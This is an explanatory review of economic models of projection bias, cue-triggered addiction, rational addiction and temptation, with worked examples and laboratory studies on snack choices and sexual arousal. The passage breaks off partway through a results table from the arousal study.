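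The asymmetry arises because she can come back another day if she doesn't buy, but can't easily reverse a purchase. A person without the bias would buy the tent on her first visit or never, since how she feels in the shop doesn't affect what the tent will be worth to her later. For the same reason, a right to cancel within a few days could help by making a purchase easier to reverse.

In the 2002 version, Loewenstein and colleagues added that people also overbuy because novelty wears off. If the tent's average value fell by 2 percent with each day of use, its 50 days would be worth about 127 in total, before subtracting the price. A buyer with an α of 0.4, shopping on an average day, would expect about 156. The bias leads people to buy too little of things they grow to like, which may be why some firms offer free trials.

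Sellers can profit from the bias by exciting customers and making it quick to buy. They can also sell long commitments to things people would otherwise pay for one day at a time. Loewenstein and colleagues cited a study of three New England health clubs by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in which flat monthly fees worked out to $17 per visit and yearly fees to $15, although members could have paid $10 per visit. Projection bias could explain this if people join when they are enthusiastic about exercise and expect the feeling to last. DellaVigna and Malmendier instead proposed that members overestimate their future self-control. This also accounts for members' delay in cancelling, which projection bias doesn't explain well.

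### Spending more than planned

A person's state can also depend on what she has consumed in the past. In the economists' model of habit formation, her satisfaction depends on how far her spending exceeds the level she is used to, and that level moves towards whatever she has spent recently. Let *s* be the level she will be used to in some future year, and *s′* the level she is used to now. She predicts that spending *c* in that year will give her

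(1 − α) *f*(*c* − *s*) + α *f*(*c* − *s′*),

where *f* rises with the difference, but more and more slowly.

Someone who is used to little and has no bias would start modestly and spend more each year, so that she always had more than she was used to. Heavy early spending would make every later year feel worse by comparison. A person with projection bias gives this effect too little weight, so she plans to spend too much early in life. In the extreme case where α is 1, she plans to spend the same amount every year.

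She then spends even more than she planned, because by the second year she is used to a higher level and values extra spending more than she expected. Whether she raises her spending at once depends on the shape of *f*, but she will do so under the common assumption that people do not become more averse to a gamble of a given size as they get richer. The economists proved this for a life of three periods and conjectured that it holds for longer ones. Their results also exclude people whose initial habit is so expensive that they would do best to break it.

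The 2002 version includes a worked example. A person with an α of 1 will live for 60 years, earns $1,000 in each year that she works, and enjoys extra leisure once she retires. In the first year she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later she is used to spending $450, so she plans to work for 29 years and spend $484 a year. In the third year she plans on 30 years of work and $501 a year. She keeps revising her plans and never retires. Loewenstein and colleagues were wary of drawing conclusions about real retirement from the example, because the model assumes that people get used to spending but not to leisure.

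People also save less than they planned if they have a self-control problem that they don't foresee, so a shortfall in saving is not enough to identify projection bias. The two explanations make different predictions for people whose wealth is falling. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, projection bias predicts that these people will save more than they planned, because they get used to living on less.

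### Starting a drug and trying to stop

Addictive drugs have both features of the spending model, since past use lowers a person's well-being and makes her want the drug more. Someone who has never been addicted may underestimate both effects. Underestimating the harm makes the drug seem more attractive than it is. The economists thought it more dangerous to underestimate the craving, because she may then start using the drug believing she will soon stop.

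Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking is worth 3 a day to the undergraduate before she is addicted and 7 a day once she is. By the time she graduates and starts a job, she will be addicted, and the lost pay and disapproval from smoking would amount to 6 a day. If her α is 0.4, she expects smoking to be worth only 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 a day by then. Since this is less than 6, she plans to quit when she starts work. But smoking turns out to be worth 7 a day to her, which is more than 6, so she goes on smoking.

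American data on high school students fit this pattern. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent predicted they might be smoking in five years. Five years later, 42 percent still smoked, and 28 percent smoked daily. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68 percent predicted they would still be smoking, and 80 percent still smoked at least half a pack a day. The light smokers' error was larger, as expected if they had little experience of craving. But Loewenstein and colleagues cautioned that the heavy smokers' optimism suggests another cause, such as overconfidence about self-control, which could also explain some of the light smokers' error.

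Craving also varies from day to day, like the appeal of the tent. It can rise after a bad day at work or in a smoke-filled room. Suppose an addict's craving averages 6 and she could give up for good only if it averaged less than 5. On a quiet day, when her craving is 2, she expects a future average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, so she tries to quit. She suffers through withdrawal, then relapses when her craving returns to normal. In a 2000 working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that the bias may lead people to try to quit too often, and without success, when their craving is low.

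The bias can also discourage someone who would have succeeded. If the addict could cope with an average craving of up to 7, she should try to quit. But on a day when her craving is 10, she expects an average of 7.6 and thinks quitting is hopeless. She would decide better on an ordinary day than on a very good or very bad one.

### Coffee mugs

People usually want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. Owning a mug is not a bodily drive, so mugs are a useful test of whether projection bias extends beyond visceral factors. In an experiment by Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein, participants who owned a coffee mug asked an average of $6.37 for it, while those without one offered an average of $1.85. The experimenters then paid both groups for guessing the other's price accurately. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay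 $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39.

Both guesses fall between the two real prices, as the model predicts. If we treat each guess as a weighted average of the guesser's own price and the other side's, the weight on the guesser's own price is 0.46 for sellers and 0.44 for buyers. These weights are not proper estimates of α, because the participants were predicting other people's prices and may have known little about strangers.

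In an earlier study, Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and predict their own selling price. Later they gave the students the mug and asked for their price again. At Carnegie Mellon University, 14 students predicted an average of $3.73 and then asked for $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 students predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. The groups were small, and the students had no incentive to predict accurately. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that people also predicted too low a price in a second study, where they had a 50 percent chance of receiving a mug.

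Projection bias may also make the endowment effect itself larger. In the 2002 version, Loewenstein and colleagues assumed that a mug has a value of *μ* in each of two periods. A person who gets one also feels a gain of *G*, and a person who gives one up feels a larger loss of *L*. Both feelings fade after the first period, but someone with projection bias expects a share α of them to continue into the second. The highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept are then

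buyer: 2*μ* + (1 + α)*G*

seller: 2*μ* + (1 + α)*L*.

If *μ* is 1, *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, a buyer without the bias will pay 3 and a seller will accept 5. With an α of 0.4, the buyer will pay 3.4 and the seller will accept 6.2, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.8. On this account, people do dislike parting with their mugs, but they overestimate how long the feeling will last.

Mispredicting an owner's attachment can also harm a negotiation. In a related experiment, participants each received $10 to buy a mug on someone else's behalf and could keep whatever they didn't spend. They bid too low and lost profitable deals. When asked why the owners wanted so much, they blamed greed and rejected explanations based on attachment to the mug.

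### Limits of the model

Simple projection bias uses the same α for every kind of state. This implies that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and cocaine craving, which is implausible because everyone has been thirsty. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore described an extension with a separate α for each kind of state. The extension works only if the states contribute separately to utility, so if thirst makes a craving worse, for example, it cannot represent how the two combine.

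The simple model also assumes that the bias is equally strong in both directions, so it cannot describe someone who predicts her hungry preferences well when full but her full preferences badly when hungry. This is a serious limitation for a theory of hot and cold states, because the two gaps may well differ in size. The economists offered a more general definition, which requires only that a person's prediction lie between her present and future tastes, and that the error grow as those tastes diverge. This definition is more realistic, but it does not give the exact predictions that made the tent example possible.

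Deciding what counts as a state is also difficult. If both smoke in the room and pressure from friends make someone want a cigarette, a modeller could treat them as two states or combine them into one. The choice makes no difference in a model of a rational person, but Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledged that it can change their model's predictions. They relied on psychological common sense to pick the natural description.

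The model also leaves out people like the shopper who knows she always overbuys when hungry. They may protect themselves with rules, such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. Loewenstein and colleagues accepted that these rules may prevent much of the harm, and suggested that a model of people who know about their own bias might fit some behaviour better.

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Participants buying mugs for someone else raised their bids towards the most profitable level over five rounds, with feedback after each. But when the experimenters replaced the mug with a different object of similar value, the participants again started by bidding too low. They had learned the price of a mug, but not that owners become attached to things. Giving participants a mug of their own before they started bidding helped much more.

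It is hard to tell from a single choice whether someone has the bias, because the woman who buys the tent looks just like someone who loves camping. To detect it, researchers have to compare people's plans with what they later do, or compare groups who make the same decision about the future while in different states. Later work has applied the idea to catalogue orders, gym attendance and the housing and car markets, judging by the reference list of the online entry *Projection bias*.

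### Salience and attribution bias

Even a comparison between hungry and well-fed shoppers allows explanations other than projection bias. Schilbach pointed out that hunger may make some foods more salient. A hungry shopper may notice crisps she would otherwise have walked past, and buy them without making any mistake about how hungry she will be on Thursday. Giving some shoppers a snack at the door doesn't settle the question, because a snack could change both what they notice and what they predict.

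Researchers can reduce the role of salience by offering everyone the same short list of foods, although hunger may still draw attention to some items. Salience is a less convincing explanation of Loewenstein and Adler's results, because their students had already seen the mug when they predicted the price they would sell it for.

Schilbach discusses attribution bias alongside projection bias. Attribution bias is an error about the past, in which a person credits a thing for enjoyment that was due to her state when she consumed it. For example, a walker who eats soup after a freezing day in the hills may conclude that the soup is exceptionally good. She might then buy six tins of it a week later, when she is warm and has just had lunch. Projection bias can't explain this purchase, since nothing in her present state makes soup attractive.

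An experiment could separate the two errors by independently varying how hungry people are when they first taste a food and how hungry they are when they decide whether to order it for a later date. Projection bias predicts that hunger during the decision will matter, while attribution bias predicts that hunger during the tasting will. The same person could make both errors, but they need different remedies. If the shopper waited until she was well fed, she would avoid projecting her hunger, but waiting would not correct the walker's opinion of the soup.

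## The cue-triggered model of addiction

People can forecast their cravings accurately and still give in to them against their own judgement, as Charlie T did when he went back to heroin. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, built an economic model for cases like his. It rests on three premises: addicts often use a drug by mistake, past use sensitises them to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this weakness and try to manage it.

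In this model, a mistake is doing something other than what one prefers, which is not the same as doing something unhealthy. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005), a plain-language account of the theory, gives the example of American visitors to London, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer from this behavior that they want to be run over.

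The economists supported all three premises with behavioural evidence. In 2000, 70 percent of smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 percent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 percent abstained for more than three months. Vietnam veterans who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, which suggests that cues matter. The veterans may have met fewer reminders of the drug at home, although they probably differed from other addicts in other ways. Addicts also take precautions. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking physically unpleasant, and some drug users enter locked clinics because they expect cravings and want to be unable to act on them.

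### How the model works

A number *s*, the addictive state, summarises a person's history with the drug. It starts at 0 and stays there until she first uses the drug. Each period of use raises it by one, up to a maximum. Each period of abstinence lowers it by one, but never back to 0, because someone who has used a drug remains at some risk from cues. In a higher addictive state, cues are more likely to trigger use, and she tends to have worse health and a lower income.

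At the start of each period she chooses one of three lifestyles. Exposure, such as going to parties where the drug is available, is the most enjoyable. Avoidance, such as staying at home, is less enjoyable but brings fewer cues. Rehabilitation is the least enjoyable and costs money, but it guarantees abstinence because the drug is out of reach. Unless she enters rehabilitation, she also decides whether she intends to use the drug.

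She makes these choices in the cold mode, in which she weighs all the consequences, including the chance that she will lose control later in the period. She may then walk past a bar where she used to drink, or smell someone else's cigarette. If a cue triggers the hot mode, she uses the drug whatever her preferences, unless she is in rehabilitation. If no cue triggers it, she carries out her plan. Either way, she begins the next period in the cold mode.

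The hot mode is narrower than a hot state. Someone with a strong craving is in a hot state even if she resists it, whereas nobody in the hot mode resists. The model also assumes that a cue changes what she does without changing her preferences. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledged in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), an earlier version of the paper, that a cue may in fact change both. They left out the change in preferences so that they could study the mistakes separately.

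In slightly simplified notation, the value of being in addictive state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = max { *u*(*a*,*s*) + *σ* *b*(*a*,*s*) + *δ*[(1 − *σ*) *V*(*s* − 1) + *σ* *V*(*s* + 1)] }.

The terms have the following meanings:

- *V*(*s*) is the highest total of present and future utility that she can expect from that state.
- "max" means that she picks the best of four plans: exposure with intended use, exposure while trying to abstain, avoidance while trying to abstain, and rehabilitation. She never combines avoidance with intended use, since someone who is going to use the drug anyway gains nothing by staying away from cues.
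- *u*(*a*,*s*) is the utility of way of living *a* without the drug. For rehabilitation, it is net of the cost of treatment.
- *b*(*a*,*s*) is the immediate benefit of using the drug.
- *σ* is the probability that she will use it under the plan. This is 1 if she intends to use it and 0 in rehabilitation. If she is trying to abstain, it is the chance that a cue will trigger the hot mode.
- *δ* is the ordinary discount on the future.
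- The square brackets contain her expected value next period, when she will be one state lower if she abstains and one state higher if she uses the drug. At either end of the scale, where she can't go further, she stays where she is.

Using the drug therefore gives her a benefit of *b* now and a loss of *δ*[*V*(*s* − 1) − *V*(*s* + 1)] later. The net loss from use is the later loss minus *b*.

### A one-period example

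Suppose that exposure is worth 10 and avoidance 8, and that an unintended use has a net cost of 9, because it gives 3 of immediate pleasure and does 12 of later harm. For a highly sensitised person, the chance of entering the hot mode is 0.4 with exposure and 0.1 with avoidance:

exposure: 10 − 0.4 × 9 = 6.4

avoidance: 8 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.1

She does better to stay at home. For a less sensitised person, the chances are 0.1 and 0.02:

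exposure: 10 − 0.1 × 9 = 9.1

avoidance: 8 − 0.02 × 9 = 7.82

This person does better by going to the party. The two people have the same preferences and differ only in their sensitivity to cues, but someone who inferred their tastes from their behaviour would conclude that the one who stays home likes parties less. Staying home gives up 2 in enjoyment, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the hot mode by more than 2/9, or about 22 percentage points.

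If further sensitisation raises the chances to 0.8 and 0.4, exposure is worth 2.8 and avoidance 4.4. Entering a clinic would then be her best choice if it is worth 5 to her.

Another dose may do little further harm to someone who has already lost her job, her friends and her health. If the later harm falls from 12 to 2 while the pleasure stays at 3, deliberate use is worth 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, more than any attempt to abstain. Bernheim and Rangel called this pattern resignation and compared it with the behavior of long-term heroin and crack users who stop trying to quit. So the model allows for deliberate drug use as well as mistakes.

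The economists also simulated whole lifetimes of drug use. For a drug resembling heroin, they let the weekly chance of unwanted use rise to 80 percent. The simulated user exposes himself to the drug at first, turns to avoidance and rehabilitation as his addiction deepens, and mostly gives up trying when it is most severe. For a drug resembling cigarettes, the chance peaks at 25 percent and the damage to health comes late, so he smokes deliberately for years before he tries to abstain. These histories look realistic, but the economists had not yet calibrated the numbers carefully to data, and the simulations show only that the model can produce such patterns.

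Recovery is harder to represent in the model. As long as cues have some chance of triggering the hot mode, a former user is never entirely safe from relapse, which matches the Alcoholics Anonymous doctrine that an alcoholic never stops being one. But many people stop without treatment. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* proposes an extension in which, as people age, the payoff from using declines and their cognitive control grows.

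### Wanting and liking

Bernheim and Rangel called some drug use a mistake mainly because of research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, monkeys received a cue a few seconds before a reward. At first their dopamine system responded when the reward arrived. After repeated trials it responded to the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the reward. When the experimenters increased the reward, the system responded twice, to the cue and then to the unexpected extra. With more trials the response to the cue grew and the second response disappeared.

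Bernheim and Rangel interpreted this as a forecasting mechanism that learns from experience how much pleasure to expect. With ordinary goods, the forecast stays roughly in line with the pleasure that follows. But addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, regardless of how much the user enjoys them. The system therefore learns to respond to drug cues far more strongly than the pleasure warrants, and the user feels this exaggerated forecast as a craving. She can sometimes override the craving by thinking about the consequences, but she can't correct the forecast by thinking.

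Their account draws on the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking. Wanting is the pull towards a reward, and liking is the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them. Rats show liking through the faces they make when they taste something sweet, and these reactions stayed normal after massive damage to their dopamine system. Injecting amphetamine into one part of that system increased rats' wanting but not their liking. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the pleasure that amphetamine and nicotine users reported.

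The distinction is still current in addiction research. In a 2025 article in the *Annual Review of Psychology* reviewing thirty years of their theory, Robinson and Berridge still held that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, and that drugs can cause long-lasting, excessive wanting in vulnerable people. They also compared the theory with rivals that attribute addiction to habit, relief from withdrawal or weakened control by the prefrontal cortex. Because they were reviewing their own theory, the article is better evidence that it remains a leading contender than that the field has accepted it over its rivals.

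Even if the distinction is right, it supports the economists' first premise only indirectly, because a person's preferences include much besides momentary pleasure. Someone training for a marathon, for example, may want to keep running long after she has stopped enjoying it, without making a mistake. So the fact that someone wants a drug more than she likes it doesn't by itself show that she uses it against her preferences. That conclusion also requires evidence about what she cares about overall, such as her repeated attempts to quit.

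The model also doesn't depend on any one account of the brain. In the 2002 version, a cue causes mistakes by drawing the addict's attention to the drug and away from the alternatives. In later versions, the mistakes come from exaggerated forecasts of pleasure, but the equation is almost unchanged. The model could therefore survive if neuroscientists revised their view of dopamine, but its success in describing behaviour would not confirm their current view.

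### Taxes, treatment and advance orders

In this model, a tax on an addictive drug may make addicts worse off, even though they consume too much of it and economists usually recommend a tax in such cases. In the cold mode, a person takes account of all the drug's consequences for her, including the risk of later mistakes, so a tax discourages use that she has correctly judged worthwhile. In the hot mode, she uses the drug at any price, so the tax makes these mistakes more expensive without preventing them.

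Suppose that ten people run the same risk of addiction and two of them become addicted. A tax of $50 a week, which only the two addicts pay, raises $100, and the government returns $10 to each of the ten. Each addict loses $40 overall and each of the others gains $10. The tax leaves the total amount of money unchanged but takes it from people whom addiction has already made poorer. Before they knew who would become addicted, all ten would have had reason to reject the tax, just as people have reason to insure their houses. A subsidy moves money the other way, so it acts as insurance against addiction, which no company sells.

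In the simulations, the best policy was a subsidy of 11 percent of the price for the heroin-like drug and 17 percent for the cigarette-like one. Bernheim and Rangel did not recommend these subsidies. They had left out harm to other people, such as passive smoking, and accepted that including it might favor a tax. Demand for the simulated cigarettes also hardly responded to price, which they thought was probably unrealistic. This weak response makes a subsidy look better than it should, because the subsidy seems to insure smokers without encouraging them to smoke.

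A ban has an advantage over a tax because it makes the drug harder to find at short notice, which can prevent some use in the hot mode. But it interferes with deliberate users, and people who become addicted anyway may face higher prices and prison.

The model gives more support to policies that remove cues, such as limits on advertising, because they reduce mistakes without restricting deliberate use. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may work as counter-cues that help a smoker resist a craving, even if she already knows the facts. But fewer cues can lead to more drug use. Suppose an advertising ban lowers the sensitised person's chance of entering the hot mode at a party from 0.4 to 0.25 but doesn't change it at home. The party is now worth 10 − 0.25 × 9 = 7.75, so she goes out instead of staying at home. She is better off by 0.65, but the ban would seem to have failed if judged by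 consumption alone, because her chance of using the drug has risen from 10 to 25 percent.

Subsidising treatment can have similar side effects. The simulations favoured subsidising 12 percent of the cost of rehabilitation for the heroin-like drug and 35 percent for the cigarette-like one. But if people expect cheap treatment once they are severely addicted, they have less reason to be careful earlier. Bernheim and Rangel concluded that subsidies reserved for the most serious addicts may increase use at earlier stages, which they took as an argument for early intervention.

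Sale on advance order is the policy that fits the model most closely. If a pharmacy fills each order the next day, people can still get the drug by planning ahead, while anyone trying to abstain can simply not order. In the one-period example, the sensitised person could go to the party without an order and get the full 10, compared with 7.1 for staying at home. This assumes that nobody at the party will share theirs, that she has not kept a dose from an earlier order, and that she can't buy the drug illegally. A craving that lasts overnight, or returns when the order is ready, would also weaken the protection. The economists proposed the scheme for recovering heroin addicts with prescriptions, where these assumptions are easier to satisfy than for cigarettes.

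### Rational addiction and responses to incentives

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, published in 1988, explains addiction without assuming that addicts make mistakes. In their model, past use of a drug lowers a person's well-being but increases how much she gains from another dose. She foresees both effects and uses the drug if the benefits outweigh the costs over her lifetime. The theory therefore implies that, as with other risky activities such as hang-gliding, a government should intervene only if she is misinformed or harms others.

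The best evidence for Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction is that addicts respond to incentives. Drug use falls when prices rise, and users cut their current consumption when they expect a price rise, which suggests that they plan ahead. Bernheim and Rangel accepted these findings and used them to support their own premise that addicts are sophisticated. In their model, people in the cold mode respond to prices just as Becker and Murphy said, and if the chance of entering the hot mode is zero, the equation reduces to an ordinary model of rational choice. Evidence that addicts sometimes plan ahead is therefore consistent with both theories.

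Rewards for abstinence are a harder case. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and his colleagues gave 40 cocaine-dependent adults the same behavioural treatment, and half of them could also earn vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. Over 24 weeks, patients who could earn vouchers averaged 11.7 consecutive weeks without cocaine, compared with 6 for the others. The trial was small, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that addicts have no control over their use.

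The model can explain this result if the rewards affect people's plans. In the advertising example, the party was worth 7.75, with a 25 percent chance of use, and staying at home was worth 7.1, with a 10 percent chance. Suppose that a clean test earns a voucher worth 5. The party is then worth 7.75 + 0.75 × 5 = 11.5, and staying at home is worth 7.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 11.6. She therefore stays at home, and her chance of using the drug falls from 25 to 10 percent, even though the voucher would have no effect on her once she was in the hot mode.

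This explanation can be tested. If people who are craving a drug regularly turn it down for money when it is in front of them, then craving does not force them to use it regardless of the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel could drop that assumption, since their own account of the brain allows people to override a craving. But if a reward can help someone do this, a higher price might help too. Taxes would then prevent some mistakes, which would weaken the argument against them. The policy conclusion depends on how people respond to prices during a craving, and statistics on total consumption can't show this.

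Rational addiction has more trouble explaining why people restrict their own choices. A person who always chooses what is best for her can't gain from having fewer options. She might enter a clinic to get away from cues, but Bernheim and Rangel pointed out that she would then prefer a clinic that also supplied the drug on request. She also wouldn't take disulfiram, which only makes a future drink less pleasant. The theory also can't account for addicts who say they would have been better off, both at the time and later, if they had not used the drug. Its defenders can reply that what people say about their choices is less reliable than the choices themselves.

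### The temptation model

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's temptation model, from 2001, explains self-restriction without mistakes. A person's well-being depends on the options that she turns down as well as the one she takes. She values a set of options *M* at

*U*(*M*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *u* is an option's value to her apart from temptation and *v* is how tempting it is. She picks the option *x* with the highest sum of the two, and *y* is the most tempting option available. Suppose that not drinking has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, while drinking has a *u* of 2 and a *v* of 2. With no alcohol in the house, she gets 5. With alcohol in the house, she still abstains, since 5 is more than 2 + 2, but the effort of resisting leaves her with 5 − 2 = 3. If the temptation rises to 4, she drinks, and ends up with 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. In both cases she would be glad to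 have the alcohol locked away, yet she never chooses wrongly given what is in front of her.

Bernheim and Rangel objected that the temptation model explains commitment only if removing the drug also removes the craving, whereas many addicts enter clinics expecting to crave the drug there. A defender of the model could reply that being unable to get the drug at least spares them the effort of resisting it. It is harder to answer the objection that addicts sometimes call their drug use a mistake while they are using, because nobody in the model can truthfully say this.

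The two models can still lead to similar policies. In *Harmful Addiction* (2007), Gul and Pesendorfer found that taxes on drugs reduce welfare while prohibition may increase it, because a tax leaves the temptation in place and a ban can remove it. One can therefore be sceptical of drug taxes without believing that drug use is a mistake.

The disagreement is hard to settle by observing choices, and Bernheim and Rangel admitted they knew of no objective way to count mistakes if people might always prefer what they choose. They suggested looking at how many people relapse within a week of deciding to quit unconditionally. This would help, but some of those who relapse may have changed their minds.

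They also saw a danger in letting governments overrule choices by calling them mistakes. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without evidence of any fault in how people made decisions. The economists therefore wanted strong scientific evidence of such a fault before anyone overrides a person's choices. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) addresses the general problem of how to judge welfare when choices are unreliable.

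### Control, prediction or a triggered mistake

Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors, the model of projection bias and the cue-triggered model can all describe the same relapse. Suppose a former smoker goes to a party intending not to smoke, but has a cigarette.

| Theory | What goes wrong | Does she foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral factors | Control: her craving outweighs her judgement of her own interest | Only partly: when calm, she underestimates the craving |
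| Projection bias | Prediction: she expected to want the cigarette less than she does | No: each forecast seems correct to her when she makes it |
| Cue-triggered model | A triggered mistake: a cue makes her smoke whatever she prefers | Yes: she knows the chance, but not when it will happen |

Loewenstein's theory and projection bias both imply that, before the party, she underestimated how strongly she would crave a cigarette there. In the cue-triggered model, she knew she had, say, a 10 percent chance of smoking, decided the party was worth the risk, and was unlucky.

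The theories also differ in scope. The theory of visceral factors covers hunger and anger, and projection bias covers coffee mugs, while the cue-triggered model is about consumption. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* treats the model's focus on consumption as a limitation, because cues can also change how people take risks, treat others and choose between present and future rewards.

Loewenstein argued that people must misunderstand themselves to some extent for addiction-like behaviour to occur. Bernheim and Rangel disagreed. They found that it can occur without any misunderstanding, since even someone who knows her chances exactly may take a risk and lose. Asking people how likely they are to relapse, and then counting how many do, would test which view is more realistic. If a hundred former smokers each put the risk at 10 percent and 40 of them relapse, the assumption that people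 foresee their risk accurately is wrong for that group.

The high school smokers discussed earlier provide a rough version of this test. The light smokers greatly underestimated how many of them would still be smoking five years later. This counts against the cue-triggered model, which assumes that people know the risks from their first use. The heavy smokers' forecasts were closer, although still too optimistic, so people may come to understand cravings through experience. If so, Bernheim and Rangel's assumption about foresight fits established addicts better than beginners, who may learn how sensitive they are to cues only after they are addicted.

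## Laboratory experiments that change people's states

The high school smokers' forecasts suggest that beginners underestimate craving, but light and heavy smokers differ in many ways besides craving. Experimenters avoid this problem by putting similar people into different states and asking them the same question. If hungry people and people who have just eaten choose different food for next Thursday, and the groups are otherwise alike, hunger caused the difference.

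### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen studied 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They told the employees at work that they were giving away snacks, and asked each person to choose one for delivery a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and *borrelnoten*, a salty nut snack. The researchers approached half of the employees just after lunch and the other half in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also told each person at which of these two times the snack would arrive. The snacks were real, and the employees did not know that they were in an experiment.

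The table gives the percentage in each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack for the following week.

| | To eat when hungry | To eat when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen when hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Chosen when sated | 56 | 26 |

People took their future hunger into account, since both those who were hungry and those who had just eaten chose unhealthy snacks more often for the late afternoon than for after lunch. But their present hunger also mattered. For the after-lunch snack, which would arrive when they were full, 42 percent of those who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 percent of those who had just eaten.

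These figures give a rough value for α, the weight that people put on their present tastes when they predict their future ones. If people choose accurately when their present state matches the future one, the accurate figures are 78 percent for the late afternoon and 26 percent for after lunch, a difference of 52 points. The figure for hungry employees choosing for after lunch was 16 points too high, which gives an α of 16/52, or 0.31. The figure for sated employees choosing for the late afternoon was 22 points too low, which gives an α of 22/52, or 0.42.

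One published table gives slightly different percentages and counts for two of the groups, which would raise the first value from 0.31 to 0.35. However, the same table also gives the rates at which people later changed their minds, and these fit the original 42 percent better.

These values are only a guide to α because they are based on shares of choices, not utilities. Suppose that hunger raises the appeal of crisps relative to an apple by 4 units, and that everyone has an α of 0.5. A hungry employee choosing a snack for after lunch will overestimate the appeal of crisps by 2. If most employees prefer the apple by 3 when they are full, this error is too small to change their choice, and the shares will suggest an α of 0. If most prefer the apple by only 1, the error will change nearly all of their choices, and the shares will suggest an α of 1. The bias is the same in both cases, but more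 people are close to indifferent in the second.

If the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve, the same percentages imply an α of 0.31 for the hungry choosers and 0.44 for the sated ones. The rough values therefore don't depend heavily on how we convert percentages into utilities. Sample size is a bigger problem, because with 50 people in each group, the margin of error on each value is about 0.3 in either direction.

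### Are the two gaps the same size?

Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the hot-to-cold and cold-to-hot gaps were about equal, at 36 and 30 points. These figures measure how far people adjusted their choices when their future state would differ from their present one, not how far they erred. Someone with no bias would adjust by 52 points, so the errors were 16 points for the hungry employees and 22 for the sated ones.

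The difference between 16 and 22 points amounts to three people in a group of 50 and was far from statistically significant. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points, so it doesn't show that the gaps are equal. It does show a hot-to-cold gap, which researchers have demonstrated less often than the reverse. It also gives some support to the simple model of projection bias, which uses one α for both directions.

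Earlier experiments by Loewenstein and his colleagues had studied states that people seldom think about. In one, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they did not foresee how curious they would become. The Amsterdam employees misjudged even hunger, a state they had experienced every day of their lives.

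### What people chose when the snack arrived

A week later, the researchers came back with a full selection and told people they could have any snack they wanted. Most of those who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds. Among employees who were hungry at this point, 82 percent of those who had planned on fruit switched to something unhealthy, while hardly anyone switched the other way. The reported rates imply that about 90 percent of the hungry employees and 76 percent of the sated ones took an unhealthy snack.

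Misprediction can't explain all of this. The employees who chose in the late afternoon for the following late afternoon were, on average, as hungry when they planned as when they ate, so they could have predicted what they would want from what they wanted at the time. Yet 78 percent planned to have an unhealthy snack and about 92 percent took one. Read and van Leeuwen compared them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they demand more restraint of their future selves than of their present ones.

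The researchers measured the empathy gap by comparing plans with other plans, because comparing sated people's plans with what hungry people ate would have mixed misprediction with a self-control problem. But self-control may still have affected their measure. They asked employees to choose the snack they would want the following week, and each answer was also an order for food. A hungry person may therefore have chosen crisps because hunger weakened her resolve to eat well, which would look the same in the results as a bad forecast.

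Using the time of day to vary hunger is another weakness, because people are also more tired in the late afternoon. Some of the difference in plans may have come from tiredness, but this doesn't affect the conclusion that a temporary state influenced plans for a time when it would have passed.

### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment: The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Decision Making*, studied a much stronger state. They recruited 35 male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, and lent each of them a laptop to use in private at home. In the calm condition, the men just answered questions. In the aroused condition, they looked at erotic photographs while masturbating, and the program let them answer only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100.

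Eleven men answered only when calm. Twelve answered when aroused and then, at least a day later, when calm. The other twelve answered three times, first when calm, then when aroused, and then when calm again. The main analysis compares the calm and aroused answers of the 24 men who gave both.

The men answered on a scale from 0 ("no") through 50 ("possibly") to 100 ("yes"). Twenty questions were about how attractive they found various sexual activities and partners, five were about what they would do to get sex, and eight were about contraception and disease. The table shows the average answers to some of the questions, including those with the largest and smallest shifts in each group.

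| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| *Attraction* | | |
| Would you find anal sex exciting? | 46 | 77 |
| Is just kissing frustrating? | 41 | 69 |
| Do you prefer sex with the light on? | 52 | 50 |
| *What they would do to get sex* | | |
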